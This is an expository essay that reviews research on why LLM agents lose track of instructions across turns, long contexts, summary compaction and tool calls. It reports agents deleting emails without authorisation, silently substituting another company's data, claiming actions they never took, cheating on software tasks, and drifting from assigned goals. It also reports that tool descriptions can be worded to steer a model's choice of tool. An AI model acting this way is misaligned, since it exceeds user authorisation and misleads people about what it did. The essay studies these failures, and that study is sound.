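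The number of turns alone doesn't cause the loss. Laban and colleagues also had two models translate a ten-sentence document that arrived two sentences at a time, and the scores did not fall. Each new message in that task only adds text to translate, whereas "two melt every 15 minutes" changes the answer to the whole problem. The traveller's message about her brother also changes the whole answer.

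### Best runs and worst runs

A drop in the average can mean that a model has stopped being able to do some tasks, or that it does them less consistently. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, giving a set of scores S between 0 and 100, and defined

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

Aptitude describes a model's good runs, and unreliability is the distance between its good runs and its bad ones. Both are calculated per instruction and then averaged. Their own example has ten instructions with ten runs each, where every run either succeeds (100) or fails (0):

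| Outcome | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine instructions always succeed, one always fails | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Six always succeed, four always fail | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Three succeed in 6 runs of 10, six succeed in 7 of 10, one always fails | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The average falls from 90 to 60 in both of the lower rows. In the middle row, the model can no longer do three of the nine tasks. In the last row, it can still do all nine, but none of them reliably.

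The measured results looked more like the last row. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to about 50. With a single message, GPT-4.1 had an unreliability of 14 and Llama-3.1-8B had 49. Over several messages, the figures were 47 and 56, so GPT-4.1 lost most of its advantage in reliability.

The small loss of aptitude and the large loss of reliability are partly due to how the two are defined, though. Four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong, and on these any instruction that succeeds in two to eight runs out of ten gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A fall from ten successes to eight therefore raises unreliability from 0 to 100, while a further fall from eight to two changes neither measure. Since high aptitude on these tasks means only that the model sometimes succeeds, the fall in the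 average is a better guide to what a user can expect.

Lowering the temperature did much less for reliability over several messages than it did for a single one. Laban and colleagues varied the setting for both the model under test and the simulated user, and measured unreliability:

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| FULL, model at temperature 1 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| FULL, model at 0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
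| SHARDED, model and user at 1 | 49.8 | 41.0 |
| SHARDED, model at 0, user at 1 | 51.0 | 31.8 |
| SHARDED, model and user at 0 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

Part of the unreliability in SHARDED comes from the simulated user, who words the same shard differently from run to run. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applies the method to questions that require a document search, reports that one clue was worded 11 different ways in 15 conversations. FULL has no such variation, so the 112% increase includes some ordinary prompt sensitivity. Setting the temperature to zero for both the simulated user and the tested model removes most of this variation, but unreliability is still about 30. Laban and colleagues attribute the remainder to small early differences that grow from turn to turn, as they did in the coding agents.

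In a separate test with 31 longer instructions, splitting each instruction across just two messages raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49, and splitting it across eight raised it to 71. Laban and colleagues conclude that how finely the user divides the information matters little. Their conclusion fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability changed little between three messages and eight, better than it fits GPT-4o.

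### Why the models do not recover

Laban and colleagues searched the recorded conversations for causes and describe four patterns.

Models often answer before they have enough information. On Python and maths tasks, the average score was 31 when the first complete answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it came in the last fifth. (On the other four tasks, models usually answered on the first turn, so there was nothing to compare.) This gap may be inflated because a conversation stops as soon as an answer is correct. If the researchers measured position against the turns that took place, every conversation whose first answer was correct would fall into the last fifth.

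A training experiment gives better evidence that early answers do harm. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to wait while information was missing, then answer as it would have if the full request had come in a single message. The model's accuracy on SHARDED rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training changed both when the model answered and how it answered, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

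Models also build on their own wrong answers. When the user adds a detail, models tend to patch the previous attempt, and each attempt is longer than the last. On four tasks, final answers in SHARDED were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, which suggests they contained leftovers from earlier guesses.

A third pattern is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, where each message adds new documents, 20% of the citations in eighth-turn summaries were to documents from the last message, 13% to those from the first, and 8% each to those from the second and third. Length is probably not the main cause, since most of the tasks fit within 8,000 tokens, though longer contexts bring problems of their own.

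Finally, longer replies tended to go with worse results. For each model and instruction, Laban and colleagues sorted the ten runs by average reply length. On Python tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 55 and those with the longest scored 43. Differences in difficulty between instructions can't explain this gap, because the runs compared had the same instruction. Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. But a complete answer is also longer than a question, so reply length may partly measure how early the model answered. On tool calls the pattern reversed, with scores of 42 for the shortest replies and 51 for the longest.

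### Repeating what the user said

If the trouble were only that earlier messages had faded, repeating them should fix it. RECAP and SNOWBALL test this, and the share of the loss that each recovers is

(score − SHARDED) / (FULL − SHARDED).

Laban and colleagues tested two models in both conditions on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers. The shares in brackets are calculated from their scores.

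| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 (44%) | 61.8 (31%) |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 (52%) | 65.3 (18%) |

The reported 15–20% gain from SNOWBALL matches the result for GPT-4o but is too low for GPT-4o-mini. RECAP recovers more, but a real harness could hardly use it in this form, because the harness has no way to determine which user message will be the last.

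RECAP also shows that missing information is only part of the problem. Its last message contains everything in CONCAT, plus a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong. GPT-4o had failed in 41% of conversations by that point, and it solved fewer than half of those after the recap. Given the same list at the start of a fresh conversation, it solved 91% of all tasks. The failed conversations probably involved harder tasks, which accounts for some of the difference, but a gap this wide is hard to explain unless the earlier exchange was interfering.

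When the researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt telling the model that details might be missing and that it could ask for them, its average score rose by only one point.

### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

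The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The Decoder describes the new test as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT, while the original 39% drop compares SHARDED with FULL. CONCAT scores were about 95% of FULL scores, so the original drop would have been roughly 36% if measured against CONCAT. The article's headline also presents 33% as the maximum loss, but its text presents it as the overall loss.

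In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a larger loss in one of these newer models. They ran the four right-or-wrong tasks five times per instruction. GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% on complete instructions to 48.5% on sharded ones, and its score for Python functions fell from 83.2% to 39.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. Liu and colleagues presented the shards in a fixed, logical order instead of letting the simulated user choose, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in The Decoder. Both sets of figures point to a large remaining loss in models released up to early 2026, and neither covers later models.

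### Is the model lost, or has it misread the user?

Liu and colleagues agree that models fill gaps with assumptions, but they attribute this to training rather than a lack of ability. Training rewards models for being helpful and often penalises evasive replies, so a provisional answer is a reasonable response to an incomplete request. In their view, the trouble starts when the user adds another detail without objecting to the answer, and the model treats this as approval when the user meant it as a correction.

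They express the idea by splitting performance into two parts. Let C be the conversation so far, I a possible intent behind it, and R the correct result. Then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C), summed over all possible intents I.

P(I | C) is the chance that the model settles on intent I, and P(R | I) is the chance that it then produces the correct result. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.9% on complete instructions and 53.6% on sharded ones. If a wrong reading never leads to a correct result, the model must have found the right intent in about 62% of the sharded conversations (0.536 / 0.869).

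This calculation assumes that the conversation stops affecting the model's work once the model knows the intent. The overlong Python programs in Laban and colleagues' data are evidence against this. They were correct, so the model had presumably understood what the user wanted, but earlier attempts still affected what it wrote.

Liu and colleagues put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant to help the assistant understand the user's intent. The mediator reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant carries out. Another model wrote the mediator's short list of rules by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions, using five examples per task. One rule is to collect every number and condition from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies.

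The mediator raised average scores by 20 to 24 percentage points, recovering about 55% to 62% of the loss for the three models. Two other methods helped GPT-4o-mini far less. A plain summary raised its average from 53.6% to 54.7% but made database queries worse. Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, raised the average to 56.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main problem, which is plausible because the model already had the facts in its context.

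They also argue, more broadly, that neither bigger models nor better training can close the gap. In their view, users leave out information needed to identify their intent, so a model can only guess what an average user would want, and a bigger model would only make that guess more precise.

That argument doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. If a sharded conversation reaches its last turn without succeeding, the user has by then revealed every shard, and models do well when they get those shards in one message. The mediator works from the same conversation, and its rules are about reading such conversations in general and contain no facts about the particular user. If the mediator can reconstruct the request, the conversation already contained the necessary information. *Found in Conversation* also recovered much of the loss in Llama-3.1-8B through training alone.

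The models in the original study kept about 60% of their score and lost about 40%, with the share kept ranging from 50.5% to 66.1%. Liu and colleagues, however, describe the 60% as a nearly constant "degradation" across those models and cite it as evidence of a limit that model size cannot change.

The claim is much stronger for conversations in which the user never gives a necessary detail. If the traveller doesn't mention her brother, the agent can't know about him from training, so it has to ask or guess.

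### How artificial the simulated user is

All of these results depend on simulated conversations, and real users behave differently. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample by hand and found that about 98% of the conversations were free of errors that affected the result. The simulation therefore ran largely as designed, but this check doesn't show that the conversations resembled real ones.

The test is probably too hard because the simulated user rarely corrects the model and just goes on to the next shard. A person who reads that Jay needs 3 hours might reply, "No, you forgot that they melt", which supplies the missing fact and rejects the answer. Liu and colleagues see this passivity as a major reason for the failures. Nobody has measured how much of the 39% would remain with a user who objects.

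Other differences make the simulation too easy. The simulated user states the goal clearly at the start, never changes its mind, never gives up, and eventually reveals everything. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey an instruction through a chat and, even with the full text in front of them, conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. For these reasons, Laban and colleagues believe their results understate the problem in real use. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) provides some support for this, citing a 2025 finding that agents scored significantly lower when researchers trained the simulated user to write more like a real one.

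The size of the drop is therefore a poor estimate of how often real conversations fail, and could be too high or too low. *SimulatorArena* (2025) noted that no benchmark had yet systematically tested whether simulated users are good stand-ins for people in evaluations of AI assistants. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because SHARDED and CONCAT use the same facts. An unrealistic simulated user also does not explain why GPT-4o still failed so often after a recap gave it all the facts at once.

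## How instructions lose force in long contexts

An agent's context can grow far beyond the 8,000 tokens that were enough for most of Laban and colleagues' tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run on some recent benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. By the end of such a run, a summary may have removed an early instruction, or the instruction may have little effect even if the model can still read it.

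### Keeping the hotel through a long run

Suppose the traveller writes in her third message that the hotel must stay booked whatever happens. She and the agent then spend an hour comparing and changing flights. By the time she asks to cancel her trip, the context has grown from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens.

Her condition now competes with much more text. For each new token, a language model uses a calculation called attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens. The weights add up to 1, so more tokens have to share the same total. In a simplified version, where the condition is a single token that scores s points higher than each of N other tokens, its weight is

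w = e^s / (e^s + N).

With s = 7, the weight is 52% among 1,000 other tokens, 10% among 10,000 and 1% among 100,000. Real models make many such calculations in every layer and can learn to score an important token much higher, so these figures illustrate how added tokens can reduce the weight but don't predict what an agent will do.

Some of the later text also resembles the condition. The hotel's terms offer free cancellation until Friday, and the traveller has asked about dropping a different hotel in Porto. The model now has to pick out the condition from several passages about hotels and cancelling.

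The agent's own actions are in the context too. If it has cancelled six flights as soon as the user asked, the context contains six examples of a request followed immediately by a cancellation. Language models tend to continue patterns, so these examples make another immediate cancellation more likely.

Different tests can show why an agent failed to follow an instruction. If it cannot answer "Which booking did I ask you to keep?", it has failed to find the fact. If it answers correctly but cancels that booking anyway, it has found the fact but not applied it. If its actions consistently favour the largest refund over what the user asked for, it is pursuing another goal.

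### Failing to find a fact

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) drew attention to the effect of position. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), the earlier study placed the document that answered a question at different points among documents that didn't. Models were most accurate when the answer was near the beginning or end, and least accurate when it was in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text. On long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start. The start of a long input may therefore be a worse place for an instruction than the 2023 results suggest.

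Hong, Troynikov and Huber isolated the effect of length in *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the database company Chroma. In one test, they asked models, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" and hid one sentence with the answer (to write every week) in a long text. They changed only the amount of surrounding text, so a harder question could not explain a lower score. They tested 18 models at eight text lengths, with the answer in eleven different positions, and their experiments took about 194,000 model calls.

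Models that found the answer in short texts did worse as the texts grew. Their accuracy fell faster when the question and answer were less similar in meaning. The answer's position in the text made no notable difference in this test, so models don't always do worse when the answer is in the middle.

The researchers then added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. One gave the best tip from a college professor, and another gave a tip from the classmate and said the narrator had once thought it the best, "but not anymore". One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. When they failed, GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude models more often replied that they could not find the answer.

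Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because its software helps developers give models short, relevant passages, but it has published the code. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may find such sentences more reliably. Following an instruction also requires more than finding the sentence.

### Knowing the condition without applying it

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes cases where information is still in the context window but no longer reliably controls what an agent does. Longer input can cause similar trouble even on ordinary problems. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models performed 13.9% to 85% worse on mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, although they could retrieve everything they needed. Performance fell by a similar amount when the researchers put the evidence directly before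 the question.

Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested standing instructions in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. In one conversation, the user asks for every answer in exactly three bullet points, then asks questions that invite longer answers, such as the pros and cons of several approaches. At a chosen turn, the researchers split the conversation into two copies. They asked the next question in one copy and asked the model to state the rule in the other, so that the request to state the rule could not remind the model of it when it answered the question.

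Seven models each took 125 such tests, at depths of 3 to 12 turns. The reported scores amount to 79 failures in 875 answers. In about 70 of those failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule.

That is good evidence that a model can recall a rule and still break it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures. The model could still state the rule in 84.4% of the other failures, but there were only 32 of them. The scoring also counted an answer as a failure if it followed the rule but did not properly answer the question. And asking for the rule prompts the model to look for it, so a correct reply doesn't show that the rule was affecting its other answers.

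The average success rate in this test fell only slightly, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, so most models that ignored a rule were not gradually following it less as the conversation grew longer.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that agents followed instructions less reliably as a conversation went on, but mainly when the instructions were prohibitions. Agents in a simulated debugging session read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. The context also contained 20 descriptions of tools that the agents didn't need. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Two other models showed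 the same difference between prohibitions and requirements. Gemma 4 31B, the only other model with results for each rule, almost never broke any rule.

Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, but the evidence is incomplete. In two further models, neutral descriptions of similar length did much less harm than the extra tool descriptions, so most or all of the harm came from the content of those descriptions. Another possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that each response with an incident number gives the model an example to copy, whereas a response without bullet points shows no sign of the rule.

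"Keep the hotel" works in practice as a prohibition, even though it sounds like a requirement, because the room is already booked and the agent only has to avoid cancelling it. Gamage tested only formatting rules, with 30 trials at each depth for most models, so the percentages may not apply to bookings.

### Pursuing another goal

An agent can also start working towards the wrong goal, a problem known as goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's lasting goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that this phase was over, sell the high-emission stocks and buy cleaner ones. No stock served both goals, so the agent's trades showed which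 goal it was following.

Let φ be the share of available money that the agent invests in line with its lasting goal. The score for drift through action is

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(test),

or zero if the difference is negative. In the baseline run, the agent has only the lasting goal and starts with no stocks. If it invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2. A separate score for inaction measures how much more of its portfolio remains in stocks it should have sold.

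The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. It drifted only slightly through inaction under the hardest conditions. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action, so they tended to keep old stocks even when they bought the right new ones.

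To find the cause, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction could not explain it. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. The evidence is weak, though, because an agent that outputs nonsense cannot trade and gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal. Arike and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

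A year later, in *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found much less drift in newer models. They told agents to maximise profits, then showed them news and messages that favoured lower emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift.

That resistance partly depended on what was already in the context. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. The 30 steps came from a single GPT-4o-mini run, so other histories might give different results.

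A model's own history can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues had agents maximise profits for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. The researchers didn't announce the change, which made the new goal easy to miss, but the models could still read it in the prompt.

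Some apparent drift seems to have come from unclear instructions rather than a change of goal. GPT-5-mini followed its goal imperfectly until the researchers told it that its budget included the stocks it already held. After that, it followed the goal consistently.

Drift can also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' divergence settled around a stable level in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered it. But a stable error rate can still be dangerous over a long run. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of breaking a condition at each of 100 steps, its chance of breaking the condition at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

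### What a summary keeps

Suppose the traveller's conversation outgrows the context window just after she asks to cancel, and the harness has a model write a summary. The condition about the hotel might come through in any of these forms:

| In the summary | What it tells the agent |
|---|---|
| "Keep the hotel booked whatever happens; her brother will use the room." | The condition and the reason for it |
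| "She would like to keep the hotel if possible." | A preference to weigh against a larger refund |
| "She is cancelling trip TR-208 and wants the maximum refund." | Nothing about keeping the hotel |

The second version does harm even though it mentions the hotel, because it turns a firm condition into a preference.

A summary may omit conditions even when the model is told to include them. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the summarization instruction that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, uses. Under this instruction, a concise summary covers constraints and user preferences as well as progress, decisions and next steps, so the model writing it has to decide what will matter later.

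*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the consequences of compaction with an email agent. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. The user then sent a message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion.

| Stage | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
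|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the condition repeated by the user | 13 of 100 |

By the reported counts, the agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the condition survived (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it disappeared (37%). This is strong evidence that losing the condition mattered, although the 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each, so they were not fully independent. Repeating the condition did not prevent every deletion. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, which a reminder would have to override.

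In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 conditions into long chats, agent transcripts and research sessions, usually in the opening message. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the conditions. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Retention was higher in shorter contexts, reaching about 90% for agent transcripts of 10,000 tokens. Most methods also kept more of the conditions placed near the end of the context. Calling a condition important raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summariser.

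The low average partly reflects an artificial set-up. Wang and colleagues built each long chat from an average of about 128 separate conversations, so a sensible summariser might have treated an opening instruction as out of date. This cannot explain why no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 conditions they found in real software issues, where the agent had worked on a single issue throughout. The conditions in the main test were not hard to recognise, because a small model that read only the user's messages and listed any conditions found more than 90% of them.

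Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Of 269 user requirements from 44 sessions, 81% survived the next summary. But while summaries lost only 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, they lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch. "Keep the hotel" is an instruction of the last type. The sample is small and language models did the labelling, but the pattern is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that summaries often drop conditions on how an agent may act.

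Repeated summaries can make the loss worse. Salle and colleagues also gave agents software tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule could not be recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models lost more rules and also compacted their contexts many times per run at the lowest threshold. Agents began to cheat before the first summary, so the missing rules did not explain why they started.

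An agent loses information faster when it rewrites its memory at every step. In *AMBER* (2026), feedback about errors survived in 25.6% of runs after two steps and in 0.8% after five. The rewriting agent repeated a rejected action six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for an agent that only added to its memory.

None of this necessarily lowers a benchmark score. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about as well when Salle and colleagues compacted their contexts at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to early compaction. On a test of reproducing research papers, it scored 0.38 with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 or more. The researchers argue that compaction does less harm on these benchmarks because an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its files. The travel agent could likewise look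 up the flights again, but it would find nothing about the traveller's brother in the booking database.

### The Claude Code bug

The software around a model, called the harness, can make an agent forgetful even when the model has not changed. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the harness. One change removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context.

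Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model has access to its reasons for earlier edits and tool calls. On 26 March, Anthropic changed the harness to delete older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. This was meant to happen once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, the harness repeated the deletion on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent could lose even its reasoning about the work in progress.

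Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. It had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Some users often return to idle sessions. Willison had 11 of them open when he wrote about the bug, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

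The complaints don't show how much harm this bug did on its own, because Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and limited the length of replies on 16 April. Its account gives no failure rate for the deleted reasoning. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, removing reasoning before a summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower the score of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models affected by the bug. However, they removed reasoning only when the context was full, while Claude Code removed it on every turn.

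The bug made the harness delete the agent's reasoning but left the user's messages in place. A travel agent with the same fault could still have read "keep the hotel", but it might have lost its reasons for cancelling the bookings one at a time. A better model could not have read the deleted reasoning either, but it could have helped find the bug. When Anthropic later had its models review the code changes responsible, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

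## What goes wrong between the model and its tools

An agent can preserve the meaning of the traveller's request through a long conversation and still make a mistake in the tool call that carries it out. A call takes six steps, and each has its own typical failure. The table uses the example of her asking for a refund on her flights, which cost 410 dollars.

| Step | A typical failure |
|---|---|
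| The model reads the schema | The description omits that each direction of a flight has its own booking number |
| It decides whether to call a tool | It writes that it has refunded the flights without calling anything |
| It picks a tool | It picks cancel_booking, which pays in credit |
| It fills in the arguments | It enters 410 euros instead of 410 dollars |
| The harness runs the call | The connection fails just after the refund goes through, the harness reports an error, and the model refunds her again |
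| The model interprets the result | The tool returns "accepted", meaning that a person will review the refund, and the model tells her the money is on its way |

### A valid call with the wrong meaning

Suppose the travel company offers this tool for refunds:

```
name:         refund_booking
description:  Refunds a booking to the customer's card.
parameters:   booking_id (text: two letters, a hyphen, three digits)
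              amount (number above zero)
              currency (EUR, USD or GBP)
```

The flights cost 205 dollars each way. The company stores the outbound flight as FL-311 and the return flight as FL-312. The model writes:

```
refund_booking(booking_id = "FL-311", amount = 410, currency = "EUR")
```

This call contains two mistakes. FL-311 covers only the outbound flight, and the fare was in dollars. The call still passes every check the harness can derive from the schema, because the booking number has the right pattern, the amount is a positive number, and EUR is on the list. If the model had left out the currency or written the amount in words, the harness could have rejected the call and returned an error, and the model could have tried again.

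A schema check compares the call with a description of acceptable calls, which doesn't include the traveller's request. Her trip has four bookings (two flights, the hotel and the transfer) and the tool accepts three currencies, so twelve combinations of booking and currency pass the check. Only two, the flights in dollars, match her request. A stricter tool could look up the original payment and reject the 410 euros, but it would still accept a refund for one flight when she meant both.

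### What a description leaves out

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools offered by outside programs called MCP servers.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) defines a tool's description as everything the model can read about it. A tool is inconsistent if its code does something other than what the description claims, or has effects that the description doesn't disclose. In one example, the description promises to "search local and cloud files by name", but the code searches only local files. An agent that used this tool to look for a contract stored in the cloud would get an empty list and might conclude that the contract didn't exist. The travel company's cancel_booking has the second kind of inconsistency, because its description doesn't disclose that passing it a trip number cancels every booking in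 the trip.

Such defects seem to be common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to compare tool descriptions with code in 10,831 MCP servers. It reports 3,449 cases in which a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 in which it didn't explain what the tool returns, and 931 in which the code did something the description didn't mention. These counts are rough because they depend on one small model's reading of the code. The most common defect, a tool name that other servers also use, affected 73% of the servers, but it can only confuse an agent that loads servers with the same tool name together.

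*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. 56% did not clearly state the tool's purpose. Expanding the descriptions to cover six components that Hasan and colleagues considered necessary raised the median success rate by 5.85 percentage points, but agents also took 67.46% more steps and did worse in 16.67% of cases.

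*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that existing implementations usually load every tool's full schema, so longer descriptions also leave less of the context window for the model's reasoning. Access to tools can make a model less accurate. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) tested six models on three kinds of task and found that accuracy fell by 9.5% on average when the models could call MCP tools on their own.

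### How wording changes the choice of tool

The molecule questions showed that the wording of a request can change whether a model calls a tool. The wording of a tool's description can also change which tool the model calls.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, edited the descriptions of tools without changing the tools. Adding a single sentence to a tool's description made models use it more than seven times as often when it competed with an alternative. The order in which tools were listed also affected which of two identical tools the models chose. Faghih and colleagues present this as a weakness that a dishonest developer could exploit, but it can also happen by accident when one honest developer describes a tool more enthusiastically than another developer does.

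Wang and colleagues measured which qualities of a description matter most. They replaced each tool's name with a random identifier, so that GPT-4o-mini had to choose by description, and tested ten types of server with 100 requests each. The model selected tools 17.8% of the time when their descriptions clearly explained what they did and when to use them, compared with 6.2% when they didn't. Accurate descriptions raised selection by 8.8 percentage points, and complete ones by 5.9. When several servers did the same job, the one whose description met the researchers' full standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

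In that last test, the choice made no difference to the user because every server did the same thing. A persuasive description does harm when the tools differ and it leads the model to choose the less suitable one. These experiments are good evidence that a description can decide the choice. They don't show how often current agents choose badly, because they measured how often a model chose a tool rather than how often users got the wrong result, and Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini, which was already old in 2026.

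### Guesses in 900 recorded runs

Roig read 900 agent runs by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025). Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 each attempted ten tasks 30 times. The tasks were to create files, extract lines from long texts, and answer questions from spreadsheets and databases. Agents had 29 tools and at most 20 turns. Roig describes four recurring patterns.

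Agents often guessed at details they could have looked up. Granite usually started a database task by guessing the names of tables and columns. In one task it queried a table called "orders", but the table was actually named "enterprise_orders", so the database returned an error. Granite could recover from such errors by inspecting the database, and it solved this task in 13 of 30 runs. On an easier version with instructions to inspect the database first, it succeeded in all 30.

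Guessed values were harder to notice than guessed names. In another task, Granite filtered for the region "SW" without checking which region codes the database used. A query for a code that doesn't exist still runs, so the agent got 0 and accepted it as the answer. DeepSeek looked up the region codes in 27 of its 30 runs on the first database task and solved it every time.

Agents also replaced things they couldn't find. One task had six questions about a database, some of which were about a company that wasn't in it. The expected answer to those was 0. DeepSeek and Maverick sometimes searched for the company, found it was missing, and used the figures for a company with a similar name. DeepSeek often mentioned the substitution in its reasoning, but someone who opened the results file would have thought the figure was for the company in the question.

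The task was partly at fault because it included no instructions for handling a missing company. Roig compared it with a version that told the agent to inspect the database first and to answer 0 if a company was missing. DeepSeek's average success rate rose from 53% to 88%. Across eight batches of 30 runs, it solved between 12 and 20 per batch without the instructions and between 23 and 28 with them, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But even without the instructions, an agent could have reported that the company was missing, and it isn't reasonable to substitute another company's figures.

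In the third pattern, irrelevant data misled the agents. One task asked for the total revenue from certain orders, which was the sum of the order amounts. The database also contained a table of base prices that the agents didn't need. All three models sometimes multiplied each order amount by a base price, and this mistake caused all ten of DeepSeek's failures on the task.

Finally, agents sometimes failed while writing the call. In one run, Granite left out a closing brace. The harness reported that the call was malformed, but Granite failed to fix it in 19 further attempts. In a spreadsheet task, Maverick's output degenerated into repeated, meaningless text in 14 of its 28 failed runs.

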